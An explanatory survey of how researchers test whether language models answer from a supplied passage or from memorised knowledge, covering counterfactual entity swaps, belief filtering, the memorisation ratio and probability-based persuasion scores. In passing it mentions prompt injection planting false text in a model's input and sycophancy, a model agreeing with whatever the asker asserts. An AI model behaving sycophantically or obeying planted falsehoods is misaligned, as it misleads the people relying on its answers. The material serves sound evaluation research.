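# Testing language models with contradicted facts: knowledge conflicts, counterfactual edits and irrelevant details

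## What contradicting a text can show about a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It is trained on a very large body of writing, and many of the facts in that writing end up encoded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model will usually answer "Budapest" when asked for the capital of Hungary, even if it is given only the question. In practice, the model often also receives a text, such as a contract, a news article or a page from a search engine. Its answer can then come from the text or from training, and researchers often can't tell which from the answer alone. To separate the two, they edit the text, most often so that it contradicts what the model learned, and compare the answers before and after.

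*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a passage on the First World War. The passage contains the sentence "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917", and the model answers "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought. The researchers then replace "Germany" with "Taiwan", change nothing else, and ask again. The model still answers "Germany", which nothing in the edited sentence supports, so it must have drawn the answer from training.

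### Why an accurate passage is not enough

Before the edit, the answer "Germany" does not show whether a model used the passage. A model that looks up every answer in the passage and a model that ignores passages and repeats what it memorised would both give it. Both would also score well on a longer test, as long as the passages were accurate and the facts in them well known. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) argue in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* that when a passage in a reading-comprehension test agrees with what a model has already learned, the model may answer correctly without using the passage. With "Taiwan" in the passage, the first model answers "Taiwan" and the second still answers "Germany". Since the researchers changed only the name, a change in the answer can be attributed to that name, apart from any randomness in the model's output.

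Researchers use "parametric knowledge", or "memory", for what a model learned in training and can state without being shown a text. The context is the text given in the prompt along with the question. A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts the parametric knowledge. In the example, "Germany" is the original answer, which the model held before the edit, and "Taiwan" is the substitute answer, which the edited text supports. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) concede that "knowledge" may be too human a word for what a neural network stores, but keep it for convenience. "Reading" and "remembering" are also convenient words that may be too human.

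The test works only if the model already held the original answer. If the model never stored the fact, the passage doesn't contradict anything it holds, and answering "Taiwan" would show only that it can copy a name. One way to check is to ask the question without the passage, which gives the closed-book answer. Whether a passage creates a conflict therefore depends on the model. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* that a set of contradicting passages has to be narrowed down to the facts that the tested model holds.

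The possible outcomes also differ in how much they prove. If a model answers "Germany" without the passage and "Taiwan" with it, that is good evidence that the passage determined the answer. If it still answers "Germany", that is evidence that it answered from memory, but it may have understood the passage anyway, as Basmov and colleagues stress. A model may also name a third country or decline to answer.

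Neeman and colleagues use a wider set of passages, which catches a failure that a contradiction alone would miss. Their question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. They pair it with four passages and, for each, write down the answer that the context supports and the answer that memory supports. (They built these items to train a model to give both answers at once, but the logic serves equally well for testing.)

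| Passage | Answer from the context | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, listing Ukraine's neighbours | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Edited, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random, about a Hindu epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

A model might follow the edited passage and answer "Brazil", but answer "Ukraine" when the passage is about the epic. If it was told to answer only from the passage, the second answer is an error, even though it is true.

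Basmov and colleagues instead invent the facts. "Bigos is a stew" agrees with what a model is likely to have learned about the Polish dish, and "Bigos is a cake" contradicts it. "Zorg is a stew" does neither, because Zorg is made up. If a model can say what Zorg is, the information came from the sentence. This is arguably the cleaner test of comprehension, since a competing memory cannot explain a wrong answer about Zorg. But without a competing memory, the test cannot show whether a model follows the text or its memory when the two disagree.

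### Retrieval, and the three kinds of conflict

The question has practical weight because many systems now depend on the context winning. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to a question and hands them to a language model, which writes the answer. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, indexed them, and trained a system to retrieve the best matches for each question. In one version of their design, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately

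p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top retrieved passages *z*. The factor p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage. The factor p(y | x, z) is the probability that the language model assigns to the answer when it has both the question and that passage. Memory and context meet in this second factor. Its value depends on the passage, but also on the model's weights, and nothing in the formula fixes how much each should count.

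This design is appealing largely because an operator can update the system without retraining the model, by replacing the index, which Lewis and colleagues call a non-parametric memory, with a newer one. That benefit disappears if the model keeps giving the answers it memorised. Longpre and colleagues have this problem in mind when they treat "Germany" as the wrong answer to the edited passage.

Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict, one of which is between the context and the model's memory. They say this kind arises mainly because the world has changed since training, so that the memory is out of date, or because the context contains misinformation.

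Passages can also contradict one another, which Xu and colleagues call inter-context conflict. A search may return an old article and its correction, or a reliable page and a fabricated one. Not all of these conflicts are direct contradictions, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts them into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Memory may still influence the model's answer, but a model with no relevant memory would face the problem too.

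Finally, a model's memory can be inconsistent with itself. In this intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers to the same question phrased in two ways. Xu and colleagues name contradictory training data as one cause. Other causes are the procedure that picks each next word and later attempts to edit stored facts. The conflict does not come from a passage that an experimenter could correct. By contrast, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) observes that additional context gives the experimenter a degree of control over a context-memory conflict.

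These kinds of conflict are harder to separate in a test than in theory. If a model's closed-book answer changes with the wording of the question, it has no single original answer for a passage to contradict. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes static facts, which have only one version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. Training data tends to contain several versions of a temporal or disputable fact, so the model may have learned conflicting answers before anyone edits a passage. The opponent of the United States in 1917 is a static fact, which makes it convenient for testing in this respect.

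### Inference from a premise

Some tests have the model judge how two sentences relate instead of asking it for a fact. In natural language inference (NLI), the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 such pairs by giving people photo captions and asking them to write one new sentence of each kind. In the example from their instructions, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true of the same scene but does not follow from the caption.

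Memory can also interfere when a model judges entailment. For example, the premise might be the edited war sentence, in which the United States declares war on Taiwan, and the hypothesis might be that it declared war on Germany. The hypothesis is true but does not follow from the premise. A model that outputs "entailment" may well have responded to the truth of the hypothesis rather than its relation to the premise. Researchers use the term "attestation" when a model already treats a hypothesis as true without any premise.

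It is not obvious whether the correct label for that pair is "neutral" or "contradiction". Bowman and colleagues discuss a similar pair, in which a boat sinks in the Pacific and a boat sinks in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but otherwise both can be true. Using captions largely resolves the ambiguity, because both sentences describe one scene. Anyone who edits an inference item needs a similar convention, or the correct label after the edit will be open to dispute.

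### What each edit should do to the answer

The reasoning behind these tests comes partly from software engineering, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts two of that field's ideas to language. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the output. For example, if "Cuba" is replaced with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, a program that rates the tweet's mood should give the same rating. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to the end of the tweet should not make the rating more positive. Neither test requires knowing the correct rating of the original tweet, since both compare one output with another.

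Researchers use three kinds of edits to separate context from memory. They contradict a fact, as in the Taiwan passage, alter a statement in an inference item, or add an irrelevant detail. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) includes examples of the last two. Its premises are reports of breast cancer trials, and one of its statements, which the corresponding report entails, is that "the primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days".

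| Family | Example | Answer from a model that uses its text properly |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Germany" becomes "Taiwan" | Moves from the original answer to the substitute answer |
| Altered inference item, label-altering | "14 days" becomes "3 hours" | Changes from entailment to contradiction |
| Altered inference item, label-preserving | "14 days" becomes "2 weeks" | Stays at entailment |
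| Irrelevant detail | A definition of "lacks energy" stands next to the statement | Stays at entailment |

Label-altering edits change the correct answer, and label-preserving edits don't. A test needs both because a model could do well on either kind alone without using the report. A model that always outputs "entailment" would pass every label-preserving edit of this statement, and one that switches its answer at the slightest change of wording would do well on the label-altering edits.

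Adding an irrelevant detail, like paraphrasing, is meant to preserve the label, but it tests whether the model can ignore information rather than whether it recognises the same meaning in other words. Whoever builds the test must also judge what is irrelevant. The trial report does not define "lacks energy", so a strict logician could object that the report no longer entails everything in the lengthened statement. Jullien and colleagues stipulate that the definitions, which come from a medical thesaurus, are universally true and neutral towards the report. That seems reasonable, but a model that answered differently would not necessarily have been distracted.

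### Which source ought to win

All of these expectations require the model to follow the text over its memory. That is close to the definition of the task for inference items, but it is an assumption for questions about the world. In the Taiwan example, the model's answer is wrong if the question means "according to this passage" and right if it means "in fact". Taiwan was under Japanese rule in 1917, and Japan was fighting on the side that the United States would join. A historian given the edited passage would probably suspect a misprint and answer "Germany".

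Sometimes the contradicting text is an update. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the football World Cup as an example. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained in between has the old champion in memory. If the prompt contains the new result, the model should normally accept it. But Fouilhé and colleagues also want models to withstand false information in a prompt injection, an attack that plants text in the material a model processes. An update and a planted falsehood can take exactly the same form, a plain sentence that contradicts memory. They differ in where the sentence came from and how plausible it is, and a bare test item gives little or no information about the source.

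The text may also be fiction. If the Taiwan sentence came from a novel, "Taiwan" would correctly answer a question about the plot but not one about history. Basmov and colleagues examine a related case, hypothetical sentences. "If Bigos were a cake" does not state that bigos is a cake, so a model working only from that text should reply that the text does not contain the answer.

The text may also be false, sometimes absurdly so. One edit by Longpre and colleagues replaces Saint Peter with the United Nations at the gates of heaven. They generally want models to follow the passage, but grant that a model may have good reason to doubt this one.

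Xu and colleagues conclude that models should not blindly follow either the context or their memory. They add that methods for handling conflicts have pursued contradictory goals, some pushing models towards the context and others towards memory, because their designers did not distinguish outdated memory from misinformation. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats the two as separate problems, with more reliance on memory where the context may mislead and more on the context where memory may be outdated. Some tasks specify which source to use. For those that do not, there is no general rule, and Augenstein lists the question of when context should overwrite memory among the gaps in current research.

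A model may not have to choose between the passage and its memory. Neeman and colleagues have their model give two answers, one from each source, so that a user can see the disagreement. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) go further in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* and score disclosure. They consider how a model should limit the damage when a user unknowingly supplies an erroneous document. Among other things, it should flag the conflict, correct the claim, and make clear which statements come from the document and which from the model. By that standard, neither "Taiwan" nor "Germany" is a good answer on its own. A better answer would be that the passage has Taiwan, that this is almost certainly an error, and that the United States declared war on Germany.

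## Recording what the model believed and scoring what it answers

In every test of this kind, researchers need to record what the model believed before the edit and score what it answers afterward. "Belief" here is shorthand for an answer that the model gives reliably without help from a passage. Published tests take these two measurements in quite different ways, so two tests can report the same figure for models that behave differently.

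### Establishing the original answer

The simplest approach is to take the closed-book answer as the belief, as *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, does.

Longpre and colleagues gave the model each question with the original, unedited passage, rather than the question alone, and kept the items it answered correctly. This screens out questions the model cannot handle, but a correct answer given with an accurate passage does not prove that the model remembered it. They had trained their model further on a set of questions and answers. When they edited passages from that set, 29.5% of the responses that gave either the original or the substitute answer gave the original. On new questions whose answers never occurred in the training set, the figure was 1.5%. The model may have followed the text more readily on unfamiliar questions, or it may have had no memory of the original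 answers, which the screening would not have revealed.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, start from the closed-book answer and add several checks. Their questions come from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from database facts, and StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The procedure runs as follows:

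1. The model answers the question without a passage and writes a short passage in support of its answer. If it replies that it does not know, the researchers drop the item.
2. A separate NLI model checks that the passage entails the answer. The researchers compared this checker with their own judgement on 200 examples and found it 99% accurate.
3. The original model receives its own passage and answers the question again. If the answer changes, the item goes.

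Between 0.7% and 16.6% of answers changed in the last step, depending on the model and the question set. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model's belief may not have been firm in these cases, but some of their examples look more like slips of reasoning. OpenAI's ChatGPT first answered that a basketball game could not be completed within the Six-Day War, although its own passage put the length of a game at about two hours. When shown that passage, it gave the opposite answer. Dropping such items is sensible either way. Passing the check is weaker evidence that a belief is firm, because a model that copies its answers from any passage would pass however weak its memory was.

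*CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the questions that a model answers correctly both without evidence and with it. A correct answer without evidence indicates that the model has memorized the fact, which can't be established when the passage is always present. However, the questions are multiple-choice with four options, so some correct answers may be guesses. A model that had memorized none of the answers to 1,000 questions would get about 250 right by guessing at random without evidence, and could then find the answers to those 250 in the passages.

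In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) use questions for which the source data list at least two acceptable answers. For example, the candidate answers for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai are fishing and a group of professions that includes IT and medicine. They give the model the question with one candidate at a time and ask whether that candidate is correct, yes or no.

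Such prompts can elicit sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the asker seems to assert. A model might answer "yes" to fishing only because the prompt mentioned fishing. Sun and colleagues therefore count an answer as a belief only if the model accepts it under every paraphrase of the prompt and also rejects the alternative. They drop the item if the model accepts both candidates.

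This filter is severe for some models. Out of roughly 13,700 questions, it left 177 for OLMo2-7B and 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, two open models of about the same size, and 4,250 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. These counts probably reflect, in part, how each model responds to yes-or-no prompts. Differences in knowledge alone are unlikely to explain a 35-fold gap between models of similar size, or a lower count for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one.

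Sun and colleagues call the surviving set a conservative lower bound on what the model believes, and concede that some sycophancy may remain. The set may also include guesses. A model that had never encountered Kodimunai might consistently favour fishing because it is a likely occupation for a village.

A belief recorded in one format also does not always carry over to another. Sun and colleagues later asked the same questions as multiple choice, telling the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own belief. Even when the passage supported its recorded answer, Mistral-7B chose that answer only 62.6% of the time. They repeated their analysis on the items that models answered perfectly when the passage supported the recorded answer, and report that the overall trends held.

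### Unstable beliefs, false beliefs and different questions

These procedures either keep an item or drop it, although a belief can be more or less stable. Augenstein describes a graded measure, semantic entropy. The researcher samples many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p(g) · log p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group *g*. The result is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. Suppose that ten closed-book answers to the question about 1917 consist of five of "Germany", three of "the German Empire" and two of "Austria-Hungary". Counted as three different answers, they have an entropy of 1.03 (with natural logarithms). Once the two names for Germany are in one group, the entropy is 0.50. The grouping matters because variation in wording says little about whether the model holds conflicting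 facts.

A stable belief can still be false. In Xie and colleagues' closed-book round, GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrongly, and the smaller Llama2-7B 75.9%. The researchers kept these wrong answers because a model stores false beliefs as well as true ones. When the original answer was wrong, they used the correct answer from the database as the substitute. In one of their examples, the model names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly names Otto Preminger, so the model would correct an error by accepting the passage.

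So a model can sometimes improve its answer by following the passage, and how often this happens depends on the test's design. Su and colleagues include only correct beliefs, so a model that adopts one of their misinformation claims always replaces a correct belief with a false one. In the data of Sun and colleagues, the original answer and its more plausible rival are both acceptable. A score that records only how often a model keeps its original answer does not distinguish these cases.

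The filters also leave different questions for different models. Xie and colleagues began with 14,267 PopQA questions for each model and ended with 9,544 for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, an open model. The last filter, which required the generated counter-evidence to support the substitute answer, cut Vicuna's set in half. If the two models score differently, part of the difference may come from the questions. Comparing the models only on questions that passed the filters for both would avoid this, but the test would be smaller.

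### The memorisation ratio

Once the original answer is on record, the model answers the question again with the edited passage. Longpre and colleagues sort its answers into original, substitute and other, and define the memorisation ratio as

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitute answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model always kept to its memory when it gave one of the two answers, and a ratio of 0 means that it always followed the passage. Xie and colleagues and Su and colleagues use the same formula under other symbols. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) builds it from two recall scores, one for agreement with the model's own knowledge and one for agreement with the retrieved text.

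The other answers appear nowhere in the formula. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 / 50 = 0.40 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |

Model B always gives one of the two expected answers. Model A gives neither half the time, even though it answered all these questions correctly before the edit, as the filter of Longpre and colleagues requires. The contradiction evidently disrupted Model A, but the ratio does not show this. Model A's ratio is also less precise because it is based on 50 answers instead of 100.

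Something close to this happened in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. In one StrategyQA condition, the models saw one passage that supported their memory and two that contradicted it. Google's PaLM 2 and Vicuna-33B had almost identical memorisation ratios, 52.9% and 52.0%, but PaLM 2 chose "uncertain" on 49.0% of the questions and Vicuna-33B on only 1.9%. PaLM 2 therefore gave its original answer on about 27% of all questions, and Vicuna-33B on about 51%. For someone choosing a model to put behind a search engine, that difference could matter more than the ratio. Admitting uncertainty is arguably the better response to conflicting passages, and the ratio does not reflect it.

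Reporting all three shares solves this problem, and Longpre and colleagues do so alongside the ratio. They also examined 40 answers from the "other" category, all for passages in which another name, date, number or place of the same kind replaced the correct one. Of these answers, 47.5% did not come from the passage. For example, in one edited passage "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", but the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". Another 17.5% were unrelated pieces of the passage, and 12.5% were different answers that the passage supported.

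### From output to answer

A fifth of those 40 answers were in the wrong category, because 7.5% were variants of the original answer and 12.5% were variants of the substitute. Longpre and colleagues scored by exact match, which compares the model's answer with the expected answer character by character. The model's answer "the astros" therefore counted as "other" when the original answer was "the Houston Astros", as did "Amsterdam" when the substitute was "New Amsterdam".

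If the same proportions held for Model A above, about 4 of its 50 other answers would move to the original column and about 6 to the substitute column. The "other" share would fall from 50% to 40%, but the ratio would stay at about 0.40, only because the errors fall on both sides in similar proportions. If a test's substitute answers were long names that models tend to shorten, the scoring would miss more of them, and the ratio would overstate how much models rely on memory.

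A free-text reply can also name both Taiwan and Germany, in which case a string search finds both answers and exact match finds neither. Xie and colleagues therefore switched to multiple choice for the final scoring, with the original answer, the substitute answer and "uncertain" as the options. Sun and colleagues also switched to multiple choice, because one of their source datasets used a language model to grade free-text answers, and they found that the grader's own memory affected its grades. Their version offers four options and has the model write an explanation before it chooses.

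Multiple choice makes scoring easy, but it shows the model both competing answers, so the model can choose one that it would not have produced unprompted. The options also limit which failures a test can detect. With only the three options of Xie and colleagues, a model cannot give a third, invented answer. Su and colleagues include a third answer among their options. Their sample question asks which award the actress Anne Hathaway received, and the options are the Hugo Award (the substitute), a Primetime Emmy (the original), the PEN/Faulkner Award, and "uncertain". The memorisation ratio leaves out the last two.

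To control for the effects of the format, Xie and colleagues included a condition in which both passages supported the model's memory, so nothing in the context favoured the substitute answer. On PopQA, 99.8% of ChatGPT's definite answers matched its memory, but only 89.5% of PaLM 2's did. The rest were substitutes that neither passage supported. A small shift away from memory in another condition would therefore be weak evidence that PaLM 2 had followed the context.

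A researcher can also look at the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of reading a written answer. Su and colleagues end the prompt with "Answer:", compare the probabilities of the four option letters, and take the most probable letter as the model's choice. This removes the randomness of sampling and prevents unclear replies.

Whether comparing the probabilities of the option letters measures what a model would have answered depends on the kind of model. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that option probabilities suited earlier models, because some could output only those probabilities and others, such as GPT-3, followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret. Most chat models have since been trained further to respond to requests (instruction tuning), and they may begin a reply with a phrase like "Based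 on the passage". In that case, the letter probabilities compare four tokens that the model was not about to write.

*My Answer is C* (2024) compares first-token probabilities with written answers in instruction-tuned models and finds that the probabilities heavily misrepresent the answers. The probabilities also depend more on the prompt's format and are more biased towards particular options. According to the paper, the mismatch is especially worrying where a model is likely to refuse, since a refusal is not one of the lettered options. This matters for knowledge conflicts, where declining to choose is a reasonable response. For instruction-tuned models, scoring the written answer is therefore safer. Option probabilities are easier to justify for models without instruction tuning.

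### Persuasion and susceptibility

All the scores so far reduce each reply to a category. Suppose a passage lowers the probability of "Germany" from 0.95 to 0.55 and raises that of "Taiwan" from 0.05 to 0.45. If the model outputs its most probable answer, that answer is still "Germany", and the memorisation ratio is the same as if the passage had no effect. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) also object that the ratio gives a single number for a whole model, even though some passages are more convincing than others and some facts are easier to dislodge. The ratio also doesn't apply to passages that agree with the model's memory. Du and colleagues propose two scores based on the full probability distribution over answers.

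Take a question *q*, a context *c* and a possible answer *a*. Let p(a | q) be the probability of the answer before the context is known, and p(a | c, q) its probability with that context. The logarithm of the second divided by the first is positive if the context made the answer more likely and negative if it made it less likely. Averaging this over all answers, weighted by their probabilities with the context, gives the persuasion score of the context:

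ψ(c) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the context leaves the distribution unchanged. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and in particular to the person, place or thing that the question is about. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

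χ = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c)

To see what this measures, write the logarithm of the fraction as a difference, which splits χ into two sums. The first, Σ_c p(c) Σₐ p(a | c, q) log p(a | c, q), is minus the average entropy of the answers once the context is known. In the second, the probabilities p(a | c, q) are averaged over the contexts, which gives p(a | q), so that sum is the entropy of the answers before the context is known. Therefore

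χ = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

This quantity is the mutual information between context and answer, the amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It ranges from zero, when the context never affects the answer, to H(A | q), when the context fully determines it.

One example is the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War. The only possible answers are "Germany" and "Taiwan", and there are two equally likely passages. The probabilities are invented.

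| Context | p(Germany) | p(Taiwan) | Persuasion score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited passage | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.184 |
| Original passage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.226 |
| Average of the two, p(a \| q) | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

For the edited passage, the calculation is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) = −0.208 + 0.392 = 0.184. The susceptibility score is the mean of the two persuasion scores, 0.205. Subtracting the average entropy once the passage is known, 0.468, from the entropy before it is known, 0.673, gives the same result. The maximum possible score here is 0.673, so knowing the passage removes about 30% of the uncertainty.

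The original passage gets the higher persuasion score even though it pushes the model towards the answer it already held. The score measures how far the distribution moved but not in which direction, so a high score does not mean that a passage overcame the model's memory.

The baseline in the definition, p(a | q), is an average over contexts and may differ from the closed-book distribution. If a researcher uses the closed-book distribution instead, the average persuasion score exceeds the mutual information by the divergence between the two baselines. The drawback of the averaged baseline is that one passage's persuasion score depends on which other passages are in the sample.

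Du and colleagues applied the scores to Pythia, a family of open models, using 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital is. For each kind they took 100 entities, half real and half made up, and 600 short contexts. Each entity appeared in only six of these contexts, so its susceptibility score was mostly an average over sentences about something else. The score would probably be higher if more of the contexts concerned the entity. The researchers acknowledge that the scores depend on the sample of contexts and that their sample may not represent every application.

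They also compared the new scores with older measures. As expected, entities with a high memorisation ratio tended to have low susceptibility, while those with a low ratio could have either high or low susceptibility. A model may abandon an answer it held firmly or one it barely held, and only the first changes the distribution much. The agreement was weaker for persuasion. Contexts that got the model to adopt their answer had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59% of the question types when the questions were open, but for only 34% when they were yes-or-no. Du and colleagues call the difference surprising and suspect that it comes partly from how the models use the words "yes" and "no". At least for yes-or-no questions, the persuasion score is a poor substitute for checking what the model answered.

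Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so Du and colleagues used only the probabilities of the next token, which they describe as a potentially noisy signal. If the model's memory favors "New York" and the passage favors "New Delhi", both answers may begin with the same token, and the score could miss the conflict. This method also fails for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its first token is weak evidence of its answer.

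Later scores address these weaknesses. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) introduces a coherent persuasion score, which samples whole answers with and without the context, groups them by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and compares the two distributions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a targeted persuasion score that also accounts for the direction of the change. It measures how far a context moves the model towards a chosen target distribution, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to go. In the example above, if the target is certainty in "Taiwan" and the distance between the two answers is 1, the average distribution is 0.6 away from the target. The edited passage moves the model to 0.3 away and the original passage moves it to 0.9 away, so the two now count as opposite effects.

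Answer length also affects probability scores, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers therefore tend to score lower than short ones, and models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare. To address this, *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) proposes a continuous score that corrects for length.

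## Writing the contradiction: swapped names and generated passages

Once researchers know a model's original answer, they need a text that contradicts it. Early work mainly used two methods to write one. In entity substitution, software replaces every mention of the answer in an existing passage with another name, date, number or place. In generated counter-evidence, a language model writes a new passage that supports the substitute answer. Experiments with entity substitution in 2021 suggested that models often keep their original answer despite the passage. Experiments with generated passages in 2023 suggested that they rarely do, at least when nothing else in the prompt supports that answer. The models and scores from those experiments are out of date, but entity substitution is still in use. For example, *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses it to produce training data.

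### Swapping the name

Longpre and colleagues treat a test item as a question *q*, an answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. Substitution turns it into a new item:

(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

The question stays the same, a′ is the substitute answer, and c′ is the passage with a′ in place of every occurrence of *a*.

The software first discards any item whose answer is not a person, date, number, organisation or location. It also looks up the answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts that lists other names for the same thing. It then picks a substitute using one of four policies. The examples below use the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates.

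| Policy | Where the substitute comes from | "Saint Peter" becomes | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | A random answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Different type | A random answer of another type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entry of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
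| Alias | Another name for the original answer | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| No edit | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The researchers graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind themselves. They rated a passage as fluent if the new name fitted the sentence grammatically. To check correctness, a grader highlighted the words that answered the question, and the researchers compared them with the substitute answer. The grader highlighted something else in 18% of the same-type swaps, compared with 9% of the unedited passages.

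Alias substitution is a useful control because replacing a name with an alias contradicts nothing. Even so, the model gave neither the original name nor the alias in at least 15% of cases. Strict scoring explains part of this, since 40% of a sample of 40 such answers were variants of the original. The remaining cases suggest that editing a passage can disrupt a model even when the meaning stays the same.

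### How often memory won in 2021

Longpre and colleagues ran most of their tests on T5, a Google model, which they trained further to answer a question using one retrieved passage. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. When the answer in the passage was swapped for another of the same type, the first version still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the second up to 75%. Both answered from memory most often on questions that were in their training set or similar to those in it. The Natural Questions version rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, so a large share of its answers matched neither the original nor the substitute.

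Larger models relied more on memory. Longpre and colleagues compared versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. As model size increased, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to 50% or more on training questions and on new questions whose answers had occurred in training. On new questions with unfamiliar answers, the ratio rose only for the largest models.

The ratio also depended on the passages used in training. It rose when the researchers trained T5 on less relevant passages and fell to a minimum when they trained it on passages that always contained the answer. This makes sense because when a passage lacks the answer, as less relevant ones often do, the model can only get the training question right by memorising the answer, so training rewards it for ignoring the passage.

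On familiar questions, the model gave the substitute answer more often when it was a popular person than when it was an obscure one. When the original answer was a date or number and the substitute was a name, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. That is arguably correct, since "the United Nations" cannot answer a question about when something happened.

Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only select words from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero because the original answer was no longer in the passage. But it still picked something other than the substitute in at least 15% of cases, and in 27% on NewsQA, so preventing a model from answering from memory does not ensure that it finds the right words in the text.

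Finally, the researchers added passages with swapped names to the training set, making it about a quarter larger. The memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. On unedited passages, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9% for the training questions. But it rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for new questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA. The reliance on memory probably came from training rather than from a fixed limit of the model, since a modest amount of extra data nearly eliminated it.

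### From one passage to a hundred

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) object that real systems usually retrieve many passages. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that can process 100 passages at once, and swapped the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The memorisation ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For comparison, they cite a result from Longpre and colleagues in which 17% of the answers were the original and 47% were the substitute, a ratio of 27%.

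The contrast seems to come from the training more than from the number of passages in the test. A version that Chen and colleagues trained on 100 passages per question and tested with one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 14.1% for a version trained and tested with one passage. The single training passage contained the answer for 48.5% of questions, while a set of 100 contained it for 88.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models memorise little when the search component reliably finds the answer during training, which agrees with what Longpre and colleagues saw when they varied passage quality.

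However, the low ratio does not account for all of the model's answers. With 100 passages on Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer 2.4% of the time, the substitute 64.5% of the time, and some other answer about a third of the time.

Chen and colleagues then swapped the answer in only a random half of the passages that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, it gave them 59% and 15% of the time. The researchers infer that the model used its memory to choose between the two answers. But the substitutes were random names of the right type, and the preference for the original weakened when the researchers used more realistic alternatives, such as an answer that had been correct in another year. Some of the preference may therefore reflect how odd the random names were.

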